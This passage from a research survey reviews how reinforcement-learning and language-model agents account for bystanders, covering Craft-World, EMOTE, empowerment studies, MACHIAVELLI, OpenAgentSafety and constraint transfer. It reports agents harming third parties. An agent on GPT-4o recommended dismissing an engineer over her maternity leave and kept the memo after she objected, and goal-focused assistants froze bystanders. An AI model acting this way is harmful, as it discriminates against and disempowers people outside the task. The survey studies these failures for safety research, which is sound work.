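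The Peanut experiment gives the clearest reason to model the bystander separately. The agent that plans for its own future does almost everything right, but the next cook still cannot use the kitchen because of an allergy. The considerate agent knew about the allergy because the researchers gave it the correct value function. The experiment therefore shows how useful this knowledge is, but not how a robot could acquire it.

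### One key in Craft-World

Craft-World is a gridworld modeled on the game Minecraft. Agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one.

In one experiment the agent and a bystander work at the same time. The agent then receives a share of the bystander's reward at every step instead of a single bonus at the end:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2$$

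where *r*<sub>2</sub> is the bystander's reward. The bystander follows a fixed list of rules. It takes the key if the key is available, collects the hammer and wood, makes its box, returns the key and leaves. If the key is missing, it waits at the place where the agent could return it. It is therefore a reactive bystander. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report these returns, with α<sub>1</sub> at 1:

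| α<sub>2</sub> | What the agent does | Agent | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the bystander use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Giving back the key lowers the agent's return by 1 point and raises the bystander's by 90, so the agent does it once α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the bystander go first lowers the agent's return by another 8 points and raises the bystander's by 8, so the agent does it only when α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1. Almost all the benefit therefore comes from a very small amount of concern for the bystander, and more concern only changes who has to wait.

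More concern for the bystander can even be wasteful. In another experiment the bystander arrives after the agent has left. The agent can bring extra wood to the factory for it, but loses 12 points by doing so. The researchers trained 700 agents, raising α<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At high values the agent made large sacrifices for small benefits, and the average return of the agent and the bystander fell. This is expected, because an agent with α<sub>2</sub> at 7 will give up almost 7 points to save the bystander 1.

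In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave five language models a similar choice about a shared computing queue. They found that Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its places for another agent that could not run its own jobs.

### Objections to the estimates

The most obvious problem with Empathic DQN is that the bystander may not want what the robot wants. A robot might earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, and by the robot's standards a cat would be better off plugged in too. Bussmann and colleagues, who give this example, reply that physical damage is bad for most bodies, whereas task rewards are usually specific to the agent. They suggest labeling rewards by type, or learning which types to project onto which bystanders. A simpler remedy is to project only negative rewards. That would keep the robot from plugging in the cat,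 but the robot would still miss any harm that only cats suffer.

They also suggest that bystanders could signal when something has gone badly wrong for them. Such signals seem necessary for harms the robot cannot experience itself, though it would learn of each harm only after causing it.

Trading places also requires a lot of information. The program in the cat environment needs the cat's position and what the robot would see from there, and it constructs the swapped state even when the cat is outside the robot's view. Bussmann and colleagues call this requirement onerous. They propose using object detection to find other agents and a learned model of the world to construct the swapped view. With several bystanders, the robot would also have to combine their interests. Averaging them would allow a large harm to one person in exchange for small benefits to many, while taking the minimum would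 prioritize whoever was worst off.

*Be Considerate* avoids the swap but needs value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but say they have not tried to solve this problem. In a workshop version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong value functions might cause more harm "in a misguided effort to help others". This could happen in the garden example. If the neighbor did not mind people crossing the garden, the agent would lose 50 points because of the fence and the passer-by would have to take a detour, for no benefit.

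Even correct value functions may not be comparable across people. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 10 doesn't change what that person would choose, but it makes the agent give their interests ten times as much weight. Designers could compensate with the caring coefficients, though Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that the right values may be hard to determine. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. This is a reasonable idea of fairness, but it makes comparability more important, because the agent has to know who is worse off.

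The reward can also discourage the agent from finishing. The agent receives the score for others only when the task ends, so if it expects a bad score, it might put off finishing indefinitely. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible from every state. Under these conditions, an agent that might never finish has an expected return of minus infinity, which is worse than any final score. The proof does not cover tasks that give positive rewards along the way, such as the cat environment, which gives a point for every step of survival.

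### Learning interests from behavior

An agent could also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what bystanders want, by looking for a reward function that would explain their observed behavior. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) train an agent on a weighted combination of its own reward and the reward it infers for another agent.

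Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and their scales may differ widely. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) narrow the choice in *EMOTE* by again putting the agent in the bystander's place. If the agent collects blue pellets and the bystander collects red ones, simply swapping their positions would suggest that the bystander values blue pellets. EMOTE therefore trains an "imagination network" to make the smallest change to the scene that would lead the agent to act as the bystander did, ideally by turning the red pellets blue. The agent then evaluates the altered scene with its own *Q*, so the values it infers for the bystander have about the same scale as its own.

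In two of the test games, the bystander or one of its pellets is behind a door that only the agent can open. The agent loses 1 point for opening the door and can win without doing so. Agents with EMOTE opened it often in both games. Agents with the 2022 method opened it less reliably when only a pellet was behind it, because the method wrongly inferred that the bystander disliked having the door open. The altered scene is an image, so a person can also inspect it to see the agent's estimate of what the bystander wants.

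EMOTE needs a record of what the bystander saw and did, a new network for each bystander, and a bystander that acts with a purpose. A cat that walks at random reveals nothing about its interests, so Senadeera and colleagues did not test EMOTE on the earlier empathy experiments. Methods that infer interests from behavior therefore don't work on many of the scripted bystanders common in safety environments. For example, a rocket can kill a wandering creature in HASARD, but the creature's movements don't show that it wants to live.

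### Random rewards and a person in a vat

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, object that Empathic DQN assumes similar tasks and that *Be Considerate* needs rewards from others. They replace the agent's own task reward with a set of random reward functions. For each of these, the agent learns from experience a function *Q<sub>i</sub>* that estimates how much reward it could collect. It then receives a bonus for actions that improve the bystander's position:

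$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\big)$$

where *s*<sup>other</sup> is the state from the bystander's position and ∅ means doing nothing. A separate penalty discourages side effects. Because the rewards are random, the bonus probably measures how freely the bystander can move more than anything the bystander wants in particular.

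Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can irreversibly smash vats next to it. If it enters a vat, it is stuck for the rest of the episode, so it can learn the effects of being trapped from experience. The table gives results from the last 100 training episodes in three of the six layouts.

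| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty vat in the way** | | | | |
| Vats left intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| **Person in a vat off the route** | | | | |
| People rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| **Person in a vat beside an empty one** | | | | |
| People rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
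| Vats left intact | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |

An agent with only the side-effect penalty protected the vats and left the person inside. An agent with only the empathy bonus rescued people but also smashed an empty vat in its way. The combination handled both situations. Empathic DQN often rescued people whose vats were near the shortest route, but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

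These agents do more than avoid making anyone worse off, since the person is in trouble before the agent arrives. The test is still easy for the method because the person never moves, and the agent sees the whole grid and can fall into the same trap itself. Tong and colleagues also measured success in the layouts used for training, so the results do not show whether the agent would recognize a different kind of trouble.

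### Keeping others able to act

If a bystander's goals are unknown, an agent might at least preserve the bystander's ability to pursue them. *Be Considerate* includes a version that rewards the agent for the share of others who can still carry out a task, with the reward weighted by α<sub>2</sub>. In one example, the agent borrows a mail room key and has to leave it somewhere. When α<sub>2</sub> is 1, it leaves the key in the nearest place, which two of the five other agents can reach. At 5 it goes farther, to a room open to four of them, and at 25 it goes farther still, to the common area, where all five can get the key.

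This version counts the people who can act but doesn't measure how much control each has. Yang and colleagues measure control by effective empowerment, the mutual information between a bystander's next few actions and the resulting state. If a bystander is equally likely to make any of four moves, each leading to a different square, its empowerment over one step is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If it cannot move, every choice has the same result and its empowerment is 0. The researchers look three steps ahead and count a bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

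The assistants were trained either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the goal the user seems to have. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Raise the user's empowerment | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
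| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The largest difference comes from the power to freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and uses the freeze to stop them. The empowerment objective assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to do this. Neither objective accounts for the bystander's welfare, but the goal-focused one is far more dangerous when the assistant has this power.

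Some of the losses are failures to help. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that corner. An assistant acting at random would sometimes let the bystander out, so by comparison the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander. Measured against an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would have done no harm.

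Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of the user and the bystander together, with equal weights. They tested this in 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander when it served only the user. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

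## Simulated people in text and office environments

In a gridworld, an agent can take a person's key or block their way, but it cannot easily lie to them, blackmail them or get them fired. Text environments can represent these harms. The bystander is either a story character whose reactions were written in advance or a character played by a language model, which writes a new reply each time.

### Characters in MACHIAVELLI

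MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The agent reads a scene, picks one of several listed actions and receives the next scene. It earns points and achievements as it plays. According to *BELLS* (2024), the games have 572,322 scenes, all labeled for unethical behavior.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, list the questions behind these labels. Thirteen cover types of wrongdoing, such as killing, bullying, theft, spying and breaking promises. Another asks about the well-being of everyone who appears in the scene. It leads to a measure called disutility:

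$$\text{disutility} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[u(c_i) < 0\big]$$

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>* are the scenes the agent passes through, and *u*(*c<sub>i</sub>*) is the effect of its actions on other characters' well-being in scene *i*. The sum counts the scenes in which others end up worse off, regardless of how much. An agent that insults one person in each of ten scenes therefore scores 10, and an agent that burns down a village in a single scene scores 1.

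None of MACHIAVELLI's labels separates bystanders from other characters. A fight with the villain and an attack on a passer-by both count as physical harm. A character's role can also change during a story. For example, the agent may earn points for robbing someone it could have ignored a scene earlier. The labels therefore measure harm to characters in general, and the share done to bystanders is unknown.

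### Points and harm

Pan and colleagues trained agents on the games with a form of Q-learning. The network takes the scene and the available actions as input and estimates each action's return. They also trained a version with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts how harmful each action is. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts a penalty, λ, from the action's estimated return.

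As in the room with the vase, the penalty works only if λ is larger than what the agent gains by doing harm. Here the conscience must also detect from the text that something bad is about to happen.

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten games, training a separate agent on each for 50,000 steps. They also tried steering the trained agents with classifiers that favor less harmful actions. The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Harm scores are scaled so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100.

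| How the agent chooses | Points | Disutility | Killing | Non-physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 177 | 162 | 185 |
| Trained on points with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 124 |
| Trained on points, then steered with a weight of 0.5 | 15.6 | 102 | 101 | 89 |
| By the classifiers alone | 11.9 | 96 | 50 | 59 |
| By the true labels alone | 13.1 | 66 | 30 | 16 |

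In the last three rows, a separate agent minimized each type of harm, and the points are averages over these agents.

Training on points alone made agents considerably more harmful than random choice. This is partly because the games reward wrongdoing, and some scenes require it for progress. It may also be because the scores are totals for a whole playthrough, so an agent that gets further in the story has more opportunities to do harm. Scores also varied widely between games. The average killing score of 162, for example, has a standard deviation of 190.

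The conscience removed most of the additional harm, and the agent kept 93% of its points. Much of that harm had therefore done little to help the agent win. But at least with these methods, agents that reduced harm well below the random level earned about as few points as an agent choosing at random.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering after training produces more ethical behavior than the conscience does. But with a weight of 0.5, total violations were only slightly lower (100 against 106), and the agent lost almost half its points. A further experiment casts doubt on how much of the improvement came from recognizing harm. When they steered agents *toward* killing with a weight of 0.2, the killing score still fell from 162 to 117, compared with 104 when they steered away from killing with the same weight. Points fell to about 19 in both cases. Mixing in the classifiers probably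 made the agents' choices more random, which alone would have reduced both points and harm.

The classifiers also raised many false alarms. The one for killing caught 94% of the actions that involved killing, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. Steering could also replace one harm with another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, perhaps because lying is often the alternative to violence in the stories.

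It is less clear whether the conscience itself reduces every type of harm. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) compares Pan and colleagues' original agents and finds that the conscience improved behavior on ten measures but worsened it on deception, betrayal and trespassing. In the later experiment on ten games, however, deception and trespassing fell sharply.

Researchers now use such games mainly to evaluate language models. *TextQuests* (2025) reuses 25 text adventures, including *Zork*, and the annotations that Hendrycks and colleagues made in 2021 to study moral behavior in agents. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* lists MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests among the tests in a dashboard that ranks frontier models by safety.

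### Colleagues played by GPT-4o

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) puts language-model agents in a simulated office with a file system, a web browser, a command line and a chat tool. In many of its 356 tasks, the agent can exchange messages with colleagues or customers. The benchmark evaluates agents and does not train them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the environment would also suit reinforcement learning, but running one model through all the tasks took 24 to 30 hours on three machines. At that rate, 50,000 training episodes would take at least 140 days.

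By default, GPT-4o plays the simulated people. A file gives each person a name, age, occupation and public description, along with a private goal and a hint for achieving it. GPT-4o is prompted to pursue the goal in character, keep the conversation natural and avoid repeating itself. At each turn, the person can speak, stay silent or leave.

One such person is Mark, a 41-year-old sales director who wants the agent to delete two departments' lines from a budget spreadsheet. He has no authority to request this, and his hint is to call the result a "preview version". Mark reacts to what the agent writes but does not learn from one run to the next. He is trying to manipulate the agent, so he isn't a bystander. The people who stand to lose are in the two departments.

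This arrangement is common. In the main design with simulated people, an innocent user gives the agent a task and a colleague or customer tries to misuse the agent. The people at risk often exist only as entries in a file:

| Task | Whom the agent talks to | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a budget | Mark, who wants lines deleted | Customer support and logistics |
| Upload company documents | Nobody | Employees whose wages are in one of the files |
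| Write a meeting agenda | A salesperson who wants to go first | Colleagues with more urgent topics |
| Recommend an engineer for dismissal | Emily, an engineer | Emily |

Only the last of the tasks that Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe in detail includes a simulated person who is also the likely victim. The agent must recommend one engineer for dismissal, and its notes attribute delays to the maternity leave of an engineer named Emily. An agent running on GPT-4o recommended dismissing Emily, cited the effects of her leave in a memo and told her. Emily, also played by GPT-4o, replied that the recommendation was unfair and might reflect bias about her leave. The agent then ended the task without changing the memo.

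Emily is a third party, neither the user nor an attacker. But she is an imperfect example of a bystander, because the task is to choose someone to dismiss and she is one of the candidates. The avoidable harm is the discrimination, since the agent could have based its recommendation on performance.

### One verdict per task

OpenAgentSafety scores each task in two ways. A program checks the final state of the files and websites for a specific unsafe result, such as a deleted document, and returns 1 or 0. GPT-4.1 also reads the record of the agent's actions, looking for one unsafe behavior defined in advance. It decides whether the agent never reached the dangerous point, behaved safely, attempted the unsafe behavior or completed it.

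The second method matters for someone like Emily. A check on files can confirm that a memo names her, but it would have trouble distinguishing a discriminatory reason from a fair one. GPT-4.1 is also an unreliable judge. On a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human annotators found unsafe behavior in 72% and GPT-4.1 in only 36%. In the main results, seven models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks where they reached the dangerous point. Given the gap between GPT-4.1 and the human annotators, these rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

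Neither method measures how badly anyone was harmed. Leaking one employee's wages and leaking everyone's would both count as a single unsafe task, much as Safety Gym assigns the same cost per step to a light touch and a hard knock.

### Harm to outsiders in the benchmarks of 2026

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, phones, household planning and robot arms. The instructions contain no malicious requests, and nobody tries to manipulate the agents, so any harm comes from how they do an ordinary job. This makes it closer to the original robot-and-vase problem than most of OpenAgentSafety.

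The benchmark reports success and safety together, so a model that avoids harm only because it fails the task doesn't appear careful. GPT-5 completed 66% of the household planning tasks, 25% safely and 41% unsafely. On phone tasks, GPT-4 had a safety rate of 79%, but in 60% of all tasks it was safe and failed to complete the task.

Each task gets a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The nine risk categories include privacy leakage, physical harm and loss of property, but none separates harm to the user from harm to other people. If a robot broke its owner's lamp, the damage would fall into the same category as if it broke a visitor's glasses.

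*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also lacks this distinction. It sorts 40 benchmarks into ten categories of risk and compares their methods on six points, including where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is and how the benchmark scores safety. Neither the categories nor the six points record who is harmed, so readers can't use the taxonomy to find benchmarks that involve harm to outsiders.

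A good overall safety rating cannot fill this gap. The taxonomy's researchers ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), no better than chance. Grok 4.20, for example, ranked last at refusing harmful requests but first at resisting instructions hidden in its surroundings. If these abilities are so loosely related, neither is likely to show how a model treats people outside the conversation.

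### Fixed scripts and improvised replies

In MACHIAVELLI's fixed script, the same action in the same scene always leads to the same next scene, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains. A researcher can go back, choose differently and see exactly how the choice affected a character. Random growth in SafeLife made this kind of comparison difficult.

When GPT-4o plays a colleague, its replies may vary between runs, so a difference between two agents' results could be due to the simulated colleague. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their simulated people generally behaved consistently and rarely departed from their assigned strategies. But this consistency depends on keeping the same model in the role. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing the model that played a retail customer shifted agents' success rates by up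 to 9 percentage points.

A simulated person played by a language model can respond to actions nobody planned for. An agent in a written story can apologize only if the author included an apology among the choices, while Emily could have answered an apology, a question or an offer to rewrite the memo. She also had a reason to object, unlike the person in the battery room, who moves at random.

Simulated users can write fluently and still respond differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agents more favorably. Seshadri and colleagues found that testing with simulated users understated agents' performance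 on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Both studies concern users, who want the agent to succeed, so the results may not carry over fully to third parties. If they do, simulated bystanders will complain less than real people would, and agents will get fewer warnings. The bystanders' answers could also be too kind if they are asked afterwards how the agent treated them.

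A scripted character can be unrealistic too, but anyone can see how by reading the script. To judge a character played by a language model, researchers have to compare its replies with those of real people in the same position. Realism also depends on the actions available to the simulated person. A real engineer in Emily's position could complain to a manager or hire a lawyer, but the simulated Emily could only speak, stay silent or leave.

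## Does learned care carry over to a different bystander

Learned care carries over if an agent keeps harm low when the bystander model at test time differs from the one in training. Agents' success rates in a simulated shop shifted when researchers had a different language model play the customer. In simpler environments, the vase, cat or passer-by also follows a rule that researchers can change, and an agent that learned to spare bystanders under one rule may harm them under another.

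### What might carry over

The strictest test freezes the trained policy and places the agent among bystanders that move by a different rule. A weaker test keeps only part of what the agent learned, such as a network that predicts harm, and uses it to train a new policy in the new environment. Researchers can also keep only the training method and run it again from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did when they replaced GUARD's hazards with ghosts.

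An algorithm might train one careful agent in an environment with vases and another in an environment with pursuers, even though neither agent's policy would work well in the other's environment. In that case, only the algorithm would transfer. A robot that has stopped learning by the time it enters someone's home has to rely on the policy it already has, so testing a fixed policy on a different bystander matters most for safety.

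### One reading, several objects

Suppose a robot in Safety Gym has trained among stationary objects and has learned to stop 0.5 meters from anything in its way and wait. All distances here are measured from center to center. In the default settings of *engine.py*, a gremlin travels in a circle of radius 0.3, and the robot is too close if it comes within 0.2 of the gremlin.

| What the object does | Closest it comes to the waiting robot | Under the 0.2 limit? |
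|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0.5 | No |
| Circles, with the center of its circle directly beyond it | 0.5 | No |
| Circles, with the center directly between it and the robot | 0.1 | Yes |
| Pursues the robot without stopping | 0 | Yes |

In the third row, the center of the circle is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from the robot. The robot is therefore inside the circle, and the gremlin's path passes behind it at a distance of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The gremlin's body extends 0.1 from its center, so it would hit the robot. If the center is equally likely to lie in any direction from the gremlin, the path comes too close about 40% of the time. The robot would have to wait 0.8 meters from the gremlin to be sure of avoiding a collision. Waiting farther from the pursuer only delays its arrival, so no fixed distance is enough.

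The robot's lidar reads e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.61, in all four cases, so a policy that chooses its action from the current observation alone must treat the four objects alike. Among parked objects, waiting at a distance of 0.5 is safe, and staying farther away would only slow the robot down, so training doesn't reward it.

Memory would help, but not immediately. In the third row, the gremlin at first moves at right angles to the line between it and the robot. After a tenth of its circle, it is still 0.48 meters away, and the reading has risen only to 0.62. Its direction from the robot has changed by about 22 degrees, which is a better clue, but a robot trained only among parked objects would never have needed to learn what that clue meant.

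### Separate sensors for separate objects

Each kind of object has its own set of readings, so the robot can tell a gremlin from a vase. This helps an agent trained with both kinds, but it prevents an agent trained only with vases from applying what it learned to gremlins.

A policy trained in the Goal task has no inputs for gremlins, so its network cannot accept an observation from the Button task. If a designer added those inputs and held them at 0 during training, their weights would stay at their random starting values, because standard training changes each weight in proportion to its input's value. The first gremlin would then affect the robot's actions arbitrarily.

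Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* when they tried to move a safety module from Button to Goal. They merged all the readings into one set that gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and a label for its kind. This made the test possible, but the merged readings omit a gremlin directly behind a nearer object. A label that never appeared in training would also give the network no more useful information than an unused input.

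A simpler test would keep the same kind of object and change how it moves. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, users can alter an object's "movement paradigm", so a researcher could train an agent among circling gremlins and then make the gremlins wander or pursue the agent. The agent would still sense them through the same inputs, so any change in harm would come from the movement.

### Constraints compared with rewards

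Ray and colleagues argued that a cost for striking a human is relevant to any task. In 2019 they also conjectured that learned constraints would transfer between tasks more easily than learned rewards, partly because separating what an agent should do from what it must not do narrows the search for a solution. Their experiments did not test this conjecture, because they trained and measured each agent in the same environment.

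The room with the vase shows why they might be right. The detour there takes two extra steps, so a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase is enough to make the robot go around. In a larger room where the detour takes six extra steps, the same robot would break the vase. A constraint that allows no broken vases would still make it go around.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this. It compared inferring a cost function from an expert's safe behavior with inferring a correction to the reward. New rewards or dynamics can cancel out a transferred correction, whereas a transferred cost function keeps the agent safe in the critical regions that the two environments share. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) had already shown that a single penalty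 that works for several tasks may not exist.

Inferring a cost function requires more data. In the bounds Yue and colleagues compare, it takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, that is 100 times as many.

These results support the conjecture when the task changes. Transfer to a different bystander is harder because the bystander's movement is part of the environment's dynamics. A pursuer can make places dangerous that were safe among stationary objects, and the guarantee covers only the regions the two environments share.

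Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct objection in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They proved that, under idealized conditions, an algorithm that infers a constraint from safe demonstrations recovers the set of all states from which failure is inevitable. This set includes the states in which failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree, and the earlier states in which it can no longer be avoided. A careful driver never enters any of these states, so the demonstrations cannot reveal where the tree itself begins.

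This larger set depends on the dynamics. A car traveling at 10 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop. If it can't steer away, every position within 10 meters of the tree belongs to the set. On a slippery road that halves the braking, the stopping distance is 20 meters, so a constraint learned on the dry road would let the car get too close. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such constraints do not transfer simply to different dynamics.

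A hand-written cost for touching a bystander remains correct whether the bystander stands still, circles or pursues, but a learned rule about where the robot may safely be can be wrong once the bystander moves differently than in training. Empathic DQN's imagined swap has a similar weakness, because the robot judges the swapped position by how the cats in training moved. Ray and colleagues' example of striking a human is most convincing for the hand-written cost, but their conjecture is about learned constraints.

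An early experiment, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), successfully transferred a learned constraint to new agents. It learned the constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a simple Point robot and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both reached expert level. The experiment tested a learned module on agents with different bodies and, for Point, a different reward. The constraint described fixed features of the surroundings, so the experiment could not show what happens when a bystander moves differently.

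### A safety module in SafeLife

Miret and colleagues came closer to changing the bystander. Their method, Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL), trains two agents. A safety agent learns only to avoid side effects, and a task agent learns to earn reward while staying close to what the safety agent would do. The task agent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

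where the first term is the usual PPO loss, *D* measures how far apart the two agents' action probabilities are, and β sets how much this distance counts. The researchers tried two measures of distance, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein.

In SARL's transfer experiments, the researchers trained the safety agent in still SafeLife levels, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. They then froze it and used it to train new task agents on other tasks, including some in levels where patterns change by themselves. The experiments therefore test a learned module. For the changing levels, the researchers deliberately chose the safety agent from the less similar task, so they used the one trained on still removal levels for changing creation levels, and the one trained on still creation levels for changing removal levels.

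The weight β was 0.01 when both agents trained from scratch and 0.005 when the safety agent was transferred. The comparison agent had no safety agent and instead lost reward for side effects, with a penalty weight of 0.3. Miret and colleagues tested the agents on 100 separate levels after every 100,000 training steps. They published the outcomes as curves and described them in words:

| Levels | Transferred safety agent compared with one trained from scratch | Agent with the simple penalty |
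|---|---|---|
| Removal, still | About the same | Did slightly less of the task, with slightly fewer side effects |
| Creation, still | About the same | Similar on the task and side effects, but somewhat slower |
| Removal, changing | About the same | Failed the task and caused little damage |
| Creation, changing | Slower, and did slightly less of the task | About the same as the transferred version |

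Miret and colleagues conclude that the transferred safety agent matches one trained from scratch. This contradicts their own report that training from scratch did better in the changing creation levels. The result in the changing removal levels is more encouraging because the task agent learned its task there.

Training the safety agent in still levels may have helped. When patterns grow by themselves, a penalty for departures from the starting state also penalizes the agent for growth it did not cause. In SafeLife's original experiments, this penalty led agents to attack the yellow cells. In a still level, the agent causes every change, so the problem does not arise.

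The experiment has weaknesses, however. The Jensen–Shannon distance cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so with β at 0.005 it can add at most 0.0035 to the loss. That is half the maximum when both agents trained from scratch. A transferred safety agent with little influence would do little damage even if its advice were bad. Testing whether the advice helped would have required a task agent trained with no safety agent and no penalty, but the listed experiments do not include one.

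They also selected the best version of each agent by how quickly it finished the test levels, which makes the published results look better than they would on fresh levels. In the changing levels, the task and the behavior of the patterns changed together, so if the transferred safety agent had failed, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

### Predicting the steps until harm

Mani and colleagues' module is a network that predicts from the current state how many steps remain before the agent incurs a cost. If an agent touches a gremlin at step 60, the program labels its state at step 50 with a 10 and its state at step 55 with a 5. In the Safety Gym tasks, the network predicts up to 80 steps ahead. The policy receives the prediction as an additional input.

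The researchers tested the prediction as part of a training method within a single environment, Goal at level 1. When they trained it together with the policy, the return of Constrained Policy Optimization rose from 6.25 to 11.63, and its cost rate fell by about 7%.

To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the network in Button at level 1, where the robot has to avoid hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. They then froze it and used it to help train a new policy in Goal. The new policy learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than one without the network, but a network trained from scratch in Goal gave a better final result. They attribute this to differences in where costs occur in the two tasks. When they let the transferred network continue learning in Goal, it performed about as well in the end as the one trained from scratch, and the policy still met the limit sooner.

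Frozen knowledge of danger can therefore help an agent at first and limit it later. But hazards are the only source of cost in Goal at level 1, and they were already in Button. The network had to recognize familiar patches of floor in a new task, and it no longer needed what it had learned about gremlins. Transferring the network from Goal to Button would have been a much harder test.

They also moved a policy from Button to Goal but continued to train it there, so this did not test a frozen policy either.

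The researchers argue that their predictions should generalize because some states are dangerous whatever the agent does, such as driving in the wrong lane. That may be true of driving in the wrong lane, but the number of steps until a collision also depends on how the other party moves. A robot waiting 0.5 meters from a parked object will never collide with it, but could be hit within a few steps if the object were pursuing it.

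### Frozen policies in new surroundings

Several recent studies test policies after training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe algorithms to manage simulated diabetes. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke them with new patients. A filter that used a learned model to block unsafe actions increased the time patients spent in the target range by 13% to 14% for the stronger algorithms. The patient is the subject of the task, not a bystander, but the study shows that a policy can satisfy its constraint throughout training and still be unsafe when the dynamics change.

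Other tests change different parts of the environment. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) moved trained Point and Car robots into environments with unfamiliar parameters, and methods that could not adapt did badly. *SAFTER* (2026) ran each fixed policy for 500 episodes on each of several new maps with differently arranged obstacles. None of these studies changes only how a bystander moves. This comparison excludes robots trained to move through crowds and tested on other pedestrian models.

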